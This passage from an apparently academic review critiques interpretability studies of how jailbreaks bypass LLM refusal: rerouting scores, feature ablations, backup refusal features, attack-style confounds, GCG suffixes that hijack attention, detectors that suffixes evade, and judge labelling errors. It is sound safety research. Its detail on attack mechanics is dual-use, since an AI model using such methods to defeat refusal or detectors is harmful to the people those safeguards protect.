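With only four successes, it also matters whether each one is labelled correctly. One of the successful replies begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal. Wagle and colleagues cut the reply off after ten tokens, but they report that a longer version goes on to give technical content.

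The pattern is clearer when the attacks are split by type. Llama 2 refused all 16 direct attacks, such as orders to ignore its instructions, named personas and special "modes". Ten attacks switched topic, for example from cooking to chemistry and then to explosives. Three of these succeeded, and among the ten, rerouting correlated with success at 0.87. The fourth success, on rocket propellants, had the same structure, although a keyword rule had put it in another category.

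With that one included, there were 11 topic-switching attacks. The four successes had rerouting scores from 0.88 to 1.49, and the seven failures scored from 0.12 to 0.67. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the successes would have the four highest scores once in 330 tries. The harmful subject doesn't explain the gap by itself, because a failed attack that moved from clouds to explosives scored only 0.63. But Wagle and colleagues already knew the eleventh attack's result when they added it to the group.

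Two attempts to extend the finding didn't support it. In the first, Wagle and colleagues rebuilt the graphs for the same 30 pairs with 16 layers instead of six. The correlation fell to 0.21, with a p-value of 0.26, and a pair's score in one run was unrelated to its score in the other (a correlation of −0.06). They attribute this to transcoders that fit poorly at layers 3 and 5 to 10. But layers are numbered from zero, so the original six included layers 3 and 5, whose transcoders explained just 21% and 44% of the variance, and poor fit is a reason to doubt the six-layer result too.

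The second attempt used 500 new pairs, of which 42 attacks succeeded. The rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair. The new clean prompts had nothing to do with the attacks (one pair matched polar bears with hacking), so the two graphs had no paths in common. Under the formula, a path that disappears would score 1, but the software compares only paths that exist in both graphs and returns zero when there are none. An attack that changes nothing therefore gets the same score as one that changes everything. Wagle and colleagues fairly present this as a limit on where the measure applies, but it means the larger sample can't confirm the result from the smaller one.

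### What the rerouting score measures

The "rerouting" score follows only paths that were already strong in the clean graph, so it doesn't show that the computation leaves one path and takes another, although the name suggests this. Three of the four successes had an average above 1. If the path weights are positive, this means that some of these existing paths more than doubled in strength.

The edges also connect only features at the same token position, so the graphs omit attention, which carries the effect of an attack's wording to the position where the reply begins.

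The direction of the result is also puzzling, because failed attacks differed less from the clean prompts than successful ones did. Successful attacks get answers, as the harmless clean prompts do, while failed attacks get refusals. If the graphs captured the decision to refuse, the failed attacks should differ more. The score may instead reflect something earlier, such as how the model processes a change of subject.

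The results also don't show that safety features stay active during an attack. The clean prompts are about cooking or photosynthesis, and refusal features would normally be inactive on them. If an attack keeps those features inactive too, they appear in neither graph. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, make the general point that a feature held at zero contributes nothing to an attribution graph. In one failed attack that Wagle and colleagues examined closely, the "suppressed" features seemed to be about recipes. A plain version of the harmful request would have been a better clean prompt for testing this, since the model's refusal features would have been active on it.

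### Removing three features

The main evidence for redundancy is an ablation. For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues set to zero the three features that had emerged most strongly. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They infer that attacks spread their effect over many features, which compensate for one another.

The failure has simpler explanations. The three ablated features held only about 15% of the emerged activation. Wagle and colleagues had chosen them by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output, and they acknowledge that a very active feature may contribute little to the output. They also say other features became more active after the ablation, but they give no data for this.

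Some of the removed features may have been ones that helped the model refuse. An attack about explosives should activate features for explosives that a question about cooking does not, and the model may need those features to recognize the danger. The ablation also left untouched whatever the transcoders had failed to capture, which was a great deal. The reconstructed model's predictions were almost the same as the original's when the transcoders' errors were added back in (a KL divergence of 0.0014), but the divergence was 47 without them.

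Finally, four attempts are very few. An ablation that restored refusal half the time would fail four times in a row about one time in 16. LOCA's results come from other models, but they show that a few changes can be enough when the researcher chooses them by their estimated effect.

### How a backup hides from ablation

Redundancy would nevertheless be a serious problem for any search that tests components one at a time. Suppose a model refuses whenever feature A or feature B is active, and a harmful request activates both. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the refusal. Each feature therefore gets a score of zero, even though removing both makes the model answer. A gradient would miss them too, since slightly reducing A has no effect while B is active.

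*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts this arrangement, an OR gate, with an AND gate, in which the outcome needs both features. Applied to refusal, the two give opposite results:

| Test | Either feature is enough for refusal | Refusal needs both features |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from a refused prompt | Still refuses | Answers |
| Remove A and B from a refused prompt | Answers | Answers |
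| Restore A after an attack has switched off both | Refuses again | Still answers |

Removing one feature at a time reveals A and B only if refusal needs both, and restoring one at a time reveals them only if either is enough. Testing pairs is possible, but a layer with 4,096 features has about 8.4 million pairs, and the redundant group might include three features or ten.

A backup can also be inactive until it is needed. If B switches on only when A is missing, B is inactive whenever the model refuses normally. A successful attack must switch A off and keep B from switching on, so B is inactive in the successes too. B then doesn't differ between successes and failures, so comparing them can't find it.

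The table also distinguishes redundancy in refusal from redundancy in the attack. If either feature is enough for refusal, then refusal is redundant and an attack has to defeat both features. If refusal needs both features, the attack has redundant routes because it can succeed by switching off either one. Wagle and colleagues' claim is about redundancy in the attack, while the best evidence for backups is about redundancy in refusal.

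### Features that switch on when others are removed

That evidence comes from Prakash and colleagues' search for the features behind each refusal. Removing the features they found produced harmful answers to about 70% of the 861 requests in Llama 3.1 8B and 33% in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the same number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma.

Prakash and colleagues then checked whether the selected features were active on the requests in question. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features were inactive, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing. But when they left these features out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The inactive features must therefore have switched on once the others were gone and restored many of the refusals.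 This is much better evidence of compensation than a failed ablation, because it identifies the backup features and shows that blocking them leads to more harmful answers.

The role of the backup features is less clear. When Prakash and colleagues removed Llama's active features, 74% of the inactive ones switched on at the template's special tokens, nearly always at the marker that opens the text. The user's message comes after that marker and can't affect its activations, so for a given set of removed features, the same backups would switch on there whatever the user asked. These backups therefore can't be a second detector of harm in the request, but they could still push the model toward refusal in general, because later tokens can attend to the marker.

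To test for such a push, Prakash and colleagues raised these features at the opening marker on harmless requests. Gemma described meditation as "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher settings it called it illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced broken sentences containing the word "no". The case for real refusal backups is therefore stronger in Gemma, where the features also switched on at a wider range of tokens.

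In Llama, another of their experiments points away from redundancy. They used a model of how pairs of features interact to find several hundred more features related to the first set. Removing only these additional features produced harmful answers to 330 of the 372 requests for which removing the first set's active features had ended the refusal. Removing either set could therefore end the refusal, which is what happens when refusal needs both. The two sets also seem to be linked, because removing the additional features switched off 12% of the active features in the first set and cut the activation of the rest by 81%. This makes them look more like parts of one route than alternative routes. In Gemma, removing the additional features alone ended the refusal for only eight requests and barely affected the first set.

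### Backup or counterweight?

Self-repair, the effect that led Li and colleagues to repeat their search for neurons, may have another explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a counterweight that was active all along. Suppose a main component adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component always subtracts 30% of whatever the main one adds, for a total of 7. Removing the main component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls to 0. A researcher who expected a drop of 10 sees a drop of 7, so it looks as if something made up the other 3.

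To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. A backup's response should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should change in proportion to the signal. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a reliable response to the main signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well.

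The inactive features in Prakash and colleagues' study can't be counterweights in quite this sense, since a feature at zero isn't subtracting anything. But a fixed connection could still explain them if the active features hold the others below their threshold, so that removing the active ones lets the others activate. Ahmad and colleagues didn't study refusal, but Swain and Dutta found connections of this kind among refusal features. When they multiplied by eight the activations of the features that suppress a given refusal feature, that feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and the model answered 29% of the harmful prompts it had refused. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers led it to answer 5%.

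Whichever explanation is right, deleting components one at a time can make an important one look minor.

### Removing one feature and restoring one

Swain and Dutta also ran both single-feature tests in the table. In each of five models, they selected 50 transcoder features that were more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones, then zeroed each feature on refused prompts where it was active. For 78% to 100% of the features, depending on the model, this turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer. Zeroing the strongest feature, in Gemma 3 4B, did so on 82.5% of the prompts tested.

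In the opposite test, they took prompts on which an attack had succeeded and restored one feature to its level on the refused version of the request. This rarely brought the refusal back. They conclude that refusal is distributed over several features, which may well be true, but that doesn't make the features redundant. When removing one feature ends a refusal and restoring one doesn't bring it back, refusal probably needs several features at once. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that in small Qwen models, a probe on the whole activation vector predicted refusal better than any single direction did (about 0.85 against 0.73 at most). This shows that the information is spread out, but again not whether any of it is redundant.

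If refusal needs several features, attacks can succeed in many ways. Wagle and colleagues also believe that attacks have many ways to succeed, but they give a different reason. Swain and Dutta's comparison of refused requests with successful rewritten versions fits the idea that refusal needs several features. Of ten refusal features they followed in Qwen3 8B, six became less active under attack, two of them by more than half, and four became more active. In Gemma 3 4B, removing one feature had ended 82.5% of refusals, but that feature was 16% more active under attack. The model could depend on that feature to refuse, and the attacks could still succeed by suppressing others.

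This reading is also compatible with LOCA's short lists. If an attack switches off six features that refusal needs, restoring one will usually fail, but restoring all six should work. Kumar and Ahuja needed a similar number of patches, six to eight, in Llama 3.1 8B. Swain and Dutta restored only one feature at a time, so their results can't show whether refusal needed two more features or forty.

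## Does the comparison find the cause of success or the style of the attack?

Suppose researchers run 100 role-play attacks, of which 60 succeed, and 100 attacks that add an optimized suffix, of which 10 succeed. One SAE feature responds to role-play. Its activation averages 0.9 on role-play prompts and 0.1 on suffix prompts, whether or not the attack succeeds.

| | Role-play attacks | Suffix attacks | Feature's pooled average |
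|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 10 | 0.79 |
| Failures | 40 | 90 | 0.35 |

The feature's success-failure contrast is 0.44, but within each attack style, successes and failures don't differ. The contrast comes entirely from role-play making up 86% of the successes and 31% of the failures. Multiplying that 55-point gap by the feature's 0.8 difference between the two styles gives 0.44.

Any pooled contrast splits into two parts in this way. If $P(k|S)$ is the share of successes that use style $k$, and $\mu_{k,S}$ and $\mu_{k,F}$ are the component's averages in that style's successes and failures, then

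$$\Delta_c = \sum_k P(k|S)\,\big(\mu_{k,S}-\mu_{k,F}\big) + \sum_k \big[P(k|S)-P(k|F)\big]\,\mu_{k,F}$$

The first sum contains the differences within styles, and the second contains the effect of the mix of styles. Collecting more attacks doesn't shrink the second sum, and dividing by a standard deviation only rescales it.

The mix of attack styles can also hide a real difference or reverse its sign. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in failed role-play attacks and 0.3 in successful ones, and 0.6 in failed suffix attacks and 0.8 in successful ones. Within each style, its average is 0.2 higher in successes. But its pooled average is lower in successes (0.37) than in failures (0.45), because most of the successes are role-play attacks and most of the failures are suffix attacks.

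### Two mechanisms behind the same numbers

The role-play feature may still affect refusal even though it doesn't differ between successes and failures within either style. It may be a mediator, through which style affects refusal. Or style may be a confounder that raises the feature and separately makes the attack work, while the feature itself does nothing.

A simple example shows how a mediator could produce exactly the table above. Suppose both styles of attack use the same 100 requests, and the model answers whenever the role-play feature is stronger than the request's harm signal. That signal is below 0.1 for 10 requests, between 0.1 and 0.9 for 50, and above 0.9 for 40. If the feature is 0.9 in role-play attacks and 0.1 in suffix attacks, role-play succeeds on 60 requests and the suffix on 10. The feature fully explains why role-play works better, but it averages 0.9 in both role-play's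 successes and its failures, because they differ only in the request.

Comparing successes and failures within one style of attack can therefore show why one role-play attack works and another doesn't, but it can miss why role-play works at all.

Lowering the feature from 0.9 to 0.1 on the role-play prompts, with everything else unchanged, separates the two cases. Successes fall from 60 to 10 if the feature is a mediator, but stay at 60 if style is only a confounder. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about refusal. Activations in some layer may predict refusal very well because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both. Changing the activations can rule that out, though only for the conditions tested. The tense-reading heads in Park and colleagues' study fit either description until the team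 switched them off. Attack success then dropped partially, which suggests that the heads carry some of the effect.

Style can itself cause an attack to succeed. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used GPT-4o to remove wording such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful topic. Of 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the style words than without them. But removing those words may also have left the models with less to comply with, since a bare topic doesn't ask for anything in particular.

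A second experiment avoids that problem. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, phrased as requests for lists in one version and for poems in another. The model trained on lists became much more vulnerable to harmful requests for lists, and the one trained on poems to harmful requests for poems. Mixing in more instructions without the style weakened the effect. The same harmful topics appeared in every test style, so the match between training and test style must be responsible. If a component detects requests for lists, it could well be part of the reason the model answers, and discarding it as a mere style detector would be a mistake.

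The evidence about model internals is weaker. Models that paid more attention to the style words than to the harmful topic tended to show a larger increase in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.46. But this compares different models, so it doesn't show whether attention to style differs between successful and failed attacks on the same model.

### What each design holds fixed

Designs for comparing successes with failures differ mainly in how much of the prompt they hold constant.

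| Held fixed | What can still differ between a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Request, attack style, exact wording, chance |
| The request | Attack style, exact wording, chance |
| The request and the attack family | Exact wording, chance |
| Nearly the whole prompt | A few words, chance |
| The whole prompt | Chance alone |

Holding only the request fixed can make the style problem worse than pooling does. In the small model above, 50 requests succeed with role-play and fail with the suffix, and none succeed with the suffix and fail with role-play. Every matched pair therefore consists of a role-play success and a suffix failure, and the feature's contrast rises from 0.44 to 0.8.

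Yin and colleagues used an extreme version of this design, because only the successful prompt in each pair contains an attack template, and the template's tokens suppressed the heads they studied. Style and outcome also overlap in the work of Wagle and colleagues, who describe a divergence in the middle layers both as a mark of attack type and as a difference between a success and a failure.

Comparing attacks from the same family, as well as on the same request, removes the large differences in style but leaves fewer pairs. Each pair needs a success and a failure, and a family that nearly always works or nearly always fails supplies few such pairs. Prompts within a family can also still vary widely. Two role-play prompts can differ by hundreds of words, and one may be twice as long as the other.

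With nearly identical prompts, such as two versions of a question that differ in tense, any difference in activation must start from the few words that changed. But such pairs are unusual. If changing two words makes the model answer a request it had refused, the request was probably already close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. A component that changes the outcome in borderline cases may not be the one that a three-hundred-word attack relies on.

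Submitting the same prompt many times would keep style and request identical across successes and failures. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows that outcomes do vary under these conditions. Larsen gave four models 876 plain harmful requests, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received different labels across the 20 runs, where the possible labels were refusal, partial answer and full answer.

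But this design can't reveal any difference at the prompt's tokens. The model computes the activations for the whole prompt before it samples the first token of its reply, and randomness enters only when it samples. A success and a failure from the same prompt therefore have the same activations at every prompt token, so $\Delta_c$ is zero there for every component, including those that determine how likely the model is to refuse. For example, if a prompt succeeds in three samples out of ten, the components responsible for that 30% chance have the same activations at the prompt's tokens in all ten.

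Rounding in the hardware is a small exception. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5–12% of Larsen's requests changed label, which he attributes to rounding and to inconsistency in the judge. The activations diverge once the reply has begun, but by then they also reflect the words the model has already written. Repeated sampling is more useful for measuring how often each prompt succeeds. Researchers can then compare prompts with high and low success rates instead of sorting each prompt by one chance result.

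### Optimized suffixes, the best-controlled case

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) come closest to holding everything but the outcome fixed in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They studied suffixes made with GCG, an algorithm that searches for tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". For Gemma 2 2B, they collected about 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts.

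The suffixes are all short, mostly unreadable strings in the same place, but they vary greatly in strength. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The data therefore include many successes and failures that share both the request and the general style. Ben-Tov and colleagues also turned off random sampling and used a judge that grades replies from 0 to 1. They counted scores of 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything between as borderline, so chance and marginal labels had less influence than usual.

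A suffix comes after the request, so it can't alter the request's activations, which simplifies the analysis further. It can influence the reply through the chat-template tokens that follow it, or directly, when the model attends to the suffix while writing.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix at any layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking the other routes stopped an attack only occasionally.

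The suffix does more than get the model to begin its reply with "Sure". When the test was repeated with an agreeable opening already written into the reply, for most suffixes blocking the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had worked.

They then ran the experiment in the other direction. For 300 pairs of a successful and a failed attack on the same request, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the success into the failure. The failed prompt kept its own suffix. This patch turned most failures into successes, and extending it over the first few tokens of the reply turned a few more.

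Two details limit what the patching shows. Some failed prompts had a random suffix and others an optimized one, and the results don't separate them, so only some of the pairs hold the attack family fixed. The patch also replaces everything attention writes at those positions, from all heads in all layers, including what it copied from the request. It therefore shows where successes and failures differ but doesn't identify particular heads.

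To measure how strongly the suffix acts there, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into the contributions of the earlier tokens. If $Y$ is the whole output and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $T$, the group's dominance is

$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T,\, Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The dominance values of all the tokens add up to 1. If $Y$ is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the remaining tokens together have 0.25.

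On 30 harmful requests, they compared optimized suffixes with five other kinds: random text, an irrelevant fact, an instruction about format, a pushy demand for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak that demands agreement. Optimized suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, and the request's contribution shrank. The format instructions are a useful control because they show that adding an instruction about style doesn't produce the effect by itself.

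This is still a difference between styles, since it only shows what is distinctive about optimized suffixes. The evidence on success within that family comes from a sample of 350 suffixes, in which those that were more dominant at layer 20 tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 at the best layer.

The trend also held when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attacks that the model refused, so it can't merely reflect that the model was about to comply. The same check shows that a suffix can be highly dominant and still fail on a given request. Dominance therefore explains a suffix's general strength better than it explains the outcome of a single attack.

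Changing the dominance also changed the success rate. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the attention from the user's message to the template tokens, using a test set in which 60% of the attacks had worked. The attack success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on general tests fell by about two points or less. When they added attention to the suffix as a goal of the optimization, the average suffix for Gemma 2 2B worked on 21% of requests instead of 11%.

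The wording varies even in this comparison. One of the printed suffixes contains "tutorial" and "Sure" among the gibberish, and stronger suffixes may contain more words of that sort. A finer difference in style would then affect success through dominance, which is compatible with all of these results.

It is unknown how far the finding extends to other attacks, because the blocking and patching experiments cover only one attack family on one small model. The handwritten jailbreaks had less dominance than the optimized suffixes, so an attack may not need as much dominance as those suffixes had to succeed. Role-play text placed before a request can change the activations on the request itself, which a suffix cannot do. An attack that rewrites the request, such as the past-tense attack, has no separate attack tokens to block.

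### Detectors that may read style alone

Many studies of jailbreaks and internal activations don't consider whether the attack succeeded. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. They stacked each layer's activations for all the prompts into one three-dimensional array, compressed it to 20 factors, and gave those to a simple classifier, which separated the two kinds of prompt well in all eight models, often from the early layers on.

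Three of the eight models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or refuse. A jailbreak has little to overcome in such a model, so the classifier must be detecting something else, presumably the persona instructions and rule-breaking language in these prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a layer that separates the prompts well doesn't necessarily cause jailbreaks.

They did try an intervention, on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. They skipped any layer that the classifier flagged as strongly jailbreak-like. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. But they counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful defence. Skipping layers can break a model's output whatever those layers do, and the harmless prompts may have got normal answers only because the classifier rarely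 flagged them. A classifier that detected only the style of the attack could therefore get a similar result.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar probes detect style. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests with more than 98% accuracy on data like their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95%, so the task hardly required access to a model's internals.

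Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe that recognized harm should have classified the new versions as harmless. On one benchmark, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B classified 99.5% of the original requests correctly, but only 20.6% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded those versions to remove phrasing typical of harmful requests, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had mostly learned how the harmful requests in its training data were phrased.

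The form of an attack can also hide a prompt from a detector. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of harmless and malicious reference prompts. The detector comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which warns that jailbreak detectors tend to flag harmless questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as one about Harry Potter's criminal history.

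Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 harmful requests into one attack format, with and without its suffix, and set the detector to flag about 5% of ordinary users' prompts. On Llama 2 7B, it caught 94% of the prompts without the suffix and 11% with it. On Llama 3 8B, it caught 97% without the suffix and 0.7% with it. The requests were the same, so the suffix accounts for the whole gap. On Mistral 7B, the detector caught nearly all the prompts with or without the suffix.

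They also replaced 200 of the detector's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the format of the suffix attack, none of them from the test set. Detection of that attack on Llama 3 8B rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the 11 other attack families fell from 79% to 73%. Replacing the same number with ordinary malicious prompts had no such effect. The detector's score evidently depends a good deal on whether an attack has the same format as the reference prompts.

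A detector can protect a system even if it catches attacks by their style, but its high accuracy is poor evidence about why attacks succeed. Probes trained to predict success, such as those of Kirch and colleagues, at least use the right label, but if they are trained on a pool of different attacks, they too can rely on style.

### Looking for causes in the prompt itself

If style can be a cause, researchers can ask which of its properties matter before looking inside the model. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, using a system called Causal Analyst. They combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful queries and tried all 5,000 prompts on seven models, for 35,000 attempts. They labelled each prompt for 37 readable features, including its length, its tone, the number of steps in the task, and whether it assigns the model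 an idealized "positive character".

They then used causal discovery, a family of methods that infer from observed data which variables influence which. This produced a graph with arrows between features and from features to types of response. In the graph, the direct causes of harmful answers include a positive character, the number of task steps and the amount of background information.

Such a graph needs strong assumptions, above all that no unmeasured property of the prompts affects both a feature and the outcome. Most of the 37 features also describe the template, and the 35,000 attempts use only 100 templates, so there are far fewer independent examples of those features than there are attempts. If templates with a positive character also tend to be better written, it is hard to separate the effect of the character from the effect of the writing with this method.

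Four of the five leading direct causes of harmful answers, including a positive character, are also among the five leading causes of refusals. The same feature could push some prompts toward an answer and others toward a refusal, but the list of causes doesn't include the signs or sizes of the effects, which would show this.

Pan and colleagues offer two checks. In the first, they shuffled the data so that features no longer matched responses, and the graph shrank from 213 arrows to 78. This shows that the original graph reflects real patterns in the data, but not that those patterns are causal, because shuffling also destroys correlations due to a confounder. The role-play feature in the opening example would pass this test.

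The second check is better because it intervenes. Pan and colleagues trained a model to rewrite failed attacks to strengthen the features the graph marked as direct causes. On their own prompts, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 28.0% for a Qwen model and from 14.3% to 15.1% for Llama 3 8B. On two public benchmarks, it rose for every model tested. To rule out length as the explanation, they also padded the original prompts with meaningless tokens to nearly the same length. This changed the rate by about one point at most.

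Something in the rewriting besides length matters for Qwen, but the gain for Llama 3 is less than a point, which is too small to be strong evidence. Padding also controls only for length, while a fluent rewrite changes many other things. A stronger control would use the same model to strengthen features that the graph does not mark as causes.

The study covers only template attacks and doesn't examine activations, so it can't show which components produce the effect of a property such as a positive character. But it suggests a way to find out. Researchers could add that property to a prompt, keep the request and the rest of the template fixed, and record which components change. They could then return each of those components to its earlier level while leaving the property in the prompt. If the model refuses again, the component produces at least part of the property's effect. If the attack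 still works, the component may only respond to the property without helping the attack, or another component may also produce the effect.

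## How the choice and labelling of examples shape the result

Poorly chosen or mislabelled examples can still skew a comparison that holds the request and the attack style fixed. Researchers usually discard most of the attacks they run and rely on an imperfect judge to sort the rest into successes and failures. They then use the remaining examples to search hundreds or thousands of components.

### Which attacks survive the filters

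Yin and colleagues kept only successful attacks on requests that the model otherwise refused. This left about 3.8% of the attack samples for Llama 2 7B and 1.8% for Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that the rule limits the sample, especially for models that resist attacks well.

Kumar and Ahuja applied the same rule to a random fifth of Kirch and colleagues' attacks. This left 225 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 222 for Qwen3 8B, 334 for Gemma 2 2B and 438 for Gemma 3 27B. To save computing time, they used only 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs.

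The rule removes requests so mild that the model answers them directly, because there is no refusal to overcome. It also removes requests so severe that no attack works. Strong attack methods supply more pairs than weak ones, and Kumar and Ahuja note that their pairs are spread unevenly across the methods for this reason.

An average over successful attacks gives more weight to the methods that succeed most often. Suppose LOCA needs four patches for each of 150 successes from one method and 12 for each of 50 successes from another. The average is six patches if each attack counts equally and eight if each method does.

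Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this point about attack success rates. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that depends on a definition of success, a distribution of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. The success-failure contrast is an estimate in the same sense:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[a_c(x)\mid s=1\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[a_c(x)\mid s=0\big]$$

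Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of attack prompts, and $s$ is 1 if the attack really succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Collecting more prompts in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change $\mathcal{D}$. Yin and colleagues' findings about heads in Llama 3 8B apply to the fewer than one in 50 attacks that passed their filter. An analysis of different attacks could identify different heads, even if both analyses were correct.

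Test conditions can change which prompts succeed even when the attack success rate (ASR) stays about the same. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature hardly changed the average success rate, except at the highest settings, but made individual prompts' chances of success much more varied.

### How keeping only successes links unrelated causes

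Suppose researchers run 400 attacks in which the severity of the request has nothing to do with the strength of the attack.

| Request and attack | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild request, strong attack | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Mild request, weak attack | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Severe request, strong attack | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Severe request, weak attack | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Across all attempts, half of the mild requests and half of the severe ones are paired with a strong attack. Among the successes, 83% of the severe requests (50 of 60) are, but only 64% of the mild ones (90 of 140). A severe request rarely succeeds without a strong attack, so keeping only the successes creates a correlation between severity and attack strength, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

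Suppose an attention head responds only to severity, with an activation of 1 for severe requests and 0 for mild ones. Across all attempts, it averages 0.5 whether the attack is strong or weak. Among the successful attacks, it averages 0.36 when the attack is strong and 0.17 when it is weak. A researcher who saw only the successes might wrongly conclude that strong attacks stimulate the head, perhaps because the model detects danger in them.

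Yin and colleagues avoid the problem in their main comparison because they compare each successful attack with the plain version of the same request, which is equally severe. The bias can return when someone compares different attacks within a sample of only successful attacks, for example to find which leaves the model's harm signal most intact. Keeping the failed attempts in the analysis would remove this bias.

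### Where each study draws the line

Many responses are neither a plain refusal nor a full answer, and the studies sort them by different rules. Park and colleagues counted a response as a success only if GPT-4.1 gave it 10 out of 10. Ben-Tov and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 1 and set aside those with middle scores. Kumar and Ahuja used the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label responses to harmful requests, to decide which attacks had succeeded, but used the first token of the reply to decide whether a patch had restored refusal.

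The table shows how each rule should treat three awkward kinds of response.

| Response | 10 out of 10 | Graded, middle set aside | HarmBench classifier | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then answers in full | Success | Success | Success | Failure |
| Agrees, then says nothing useful | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Answers in part | Failure | Often set aside | Could be either | Success |

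Requiring a perfect score keeps weak answers out of the success group but puts them among the failures. A reply that scored 8 or 9 may contain most of the harmful answer but still count as a failed attack. If some of Park and colleagues' failures were partial successes, heads that help the attack could appear in both sets of circuits, and the subtraction would discard them.

Comparing only clear successes with clear failures tends to give a larger contrast than comparing all attempts would, and the result may not describe attacks that partly work.

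In one analysis, Ben-Tov and colleagues also separated the failures that begin by agreeing and then refuse, as in "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot." Suppose a component controls only the opening, and its activation is 1 when the reply begins with agreement and 0 otherwise. If every success opens with agreement and 30 of 100 failures do too, the component's contrast is 0.7. Comparing the successes with only those 30 failures gives a contrast of zero, because the component helps the model to say "Sure" but doesn't affect whether it goes on to answer.

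Responses that start as refusals but go on to answer cause problems for LOCA at two stages. Kumar and Ahuja noticed informally that the HarmBench classifier tends to label some of them harmless, which excludes those attacks from the sample. Even when the classifier labels one harmful, the first-token rule may fail on it. Replies that open like the original refusal are rare for most attack methods but very common for a few, so the rule's failures are concentrated in particular styles of attack.

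The cut-off for a partial answer also varies between judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes in its two-way comparison. JADES, one of the judges it tests, uses a cut-off of 0.25 for two labels and cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 for three. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5 from their language-model judge. The scales aren't identical, but a middling answer could count as a success in one study and a failure in another.

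### How often the judges are wrong

People don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that three experts had 95% agreement on 100 responses, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority vote on 88%. A keyword judge wrongly labelled 23% of the unsuccessful responses as jailbreaks.

The errors can be much larger than that. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 human-labelled responses. By majority vote, the human labellers counted about 270 (45%) as successes. Gao reports each judge's precision (the share of its labelled successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it finds), which we can use to work out the groups each judge would produce.

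| Judge | Labelled successes | Wrongly included | Real successes left among the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 (53%) | 52 | 7 of 281 |
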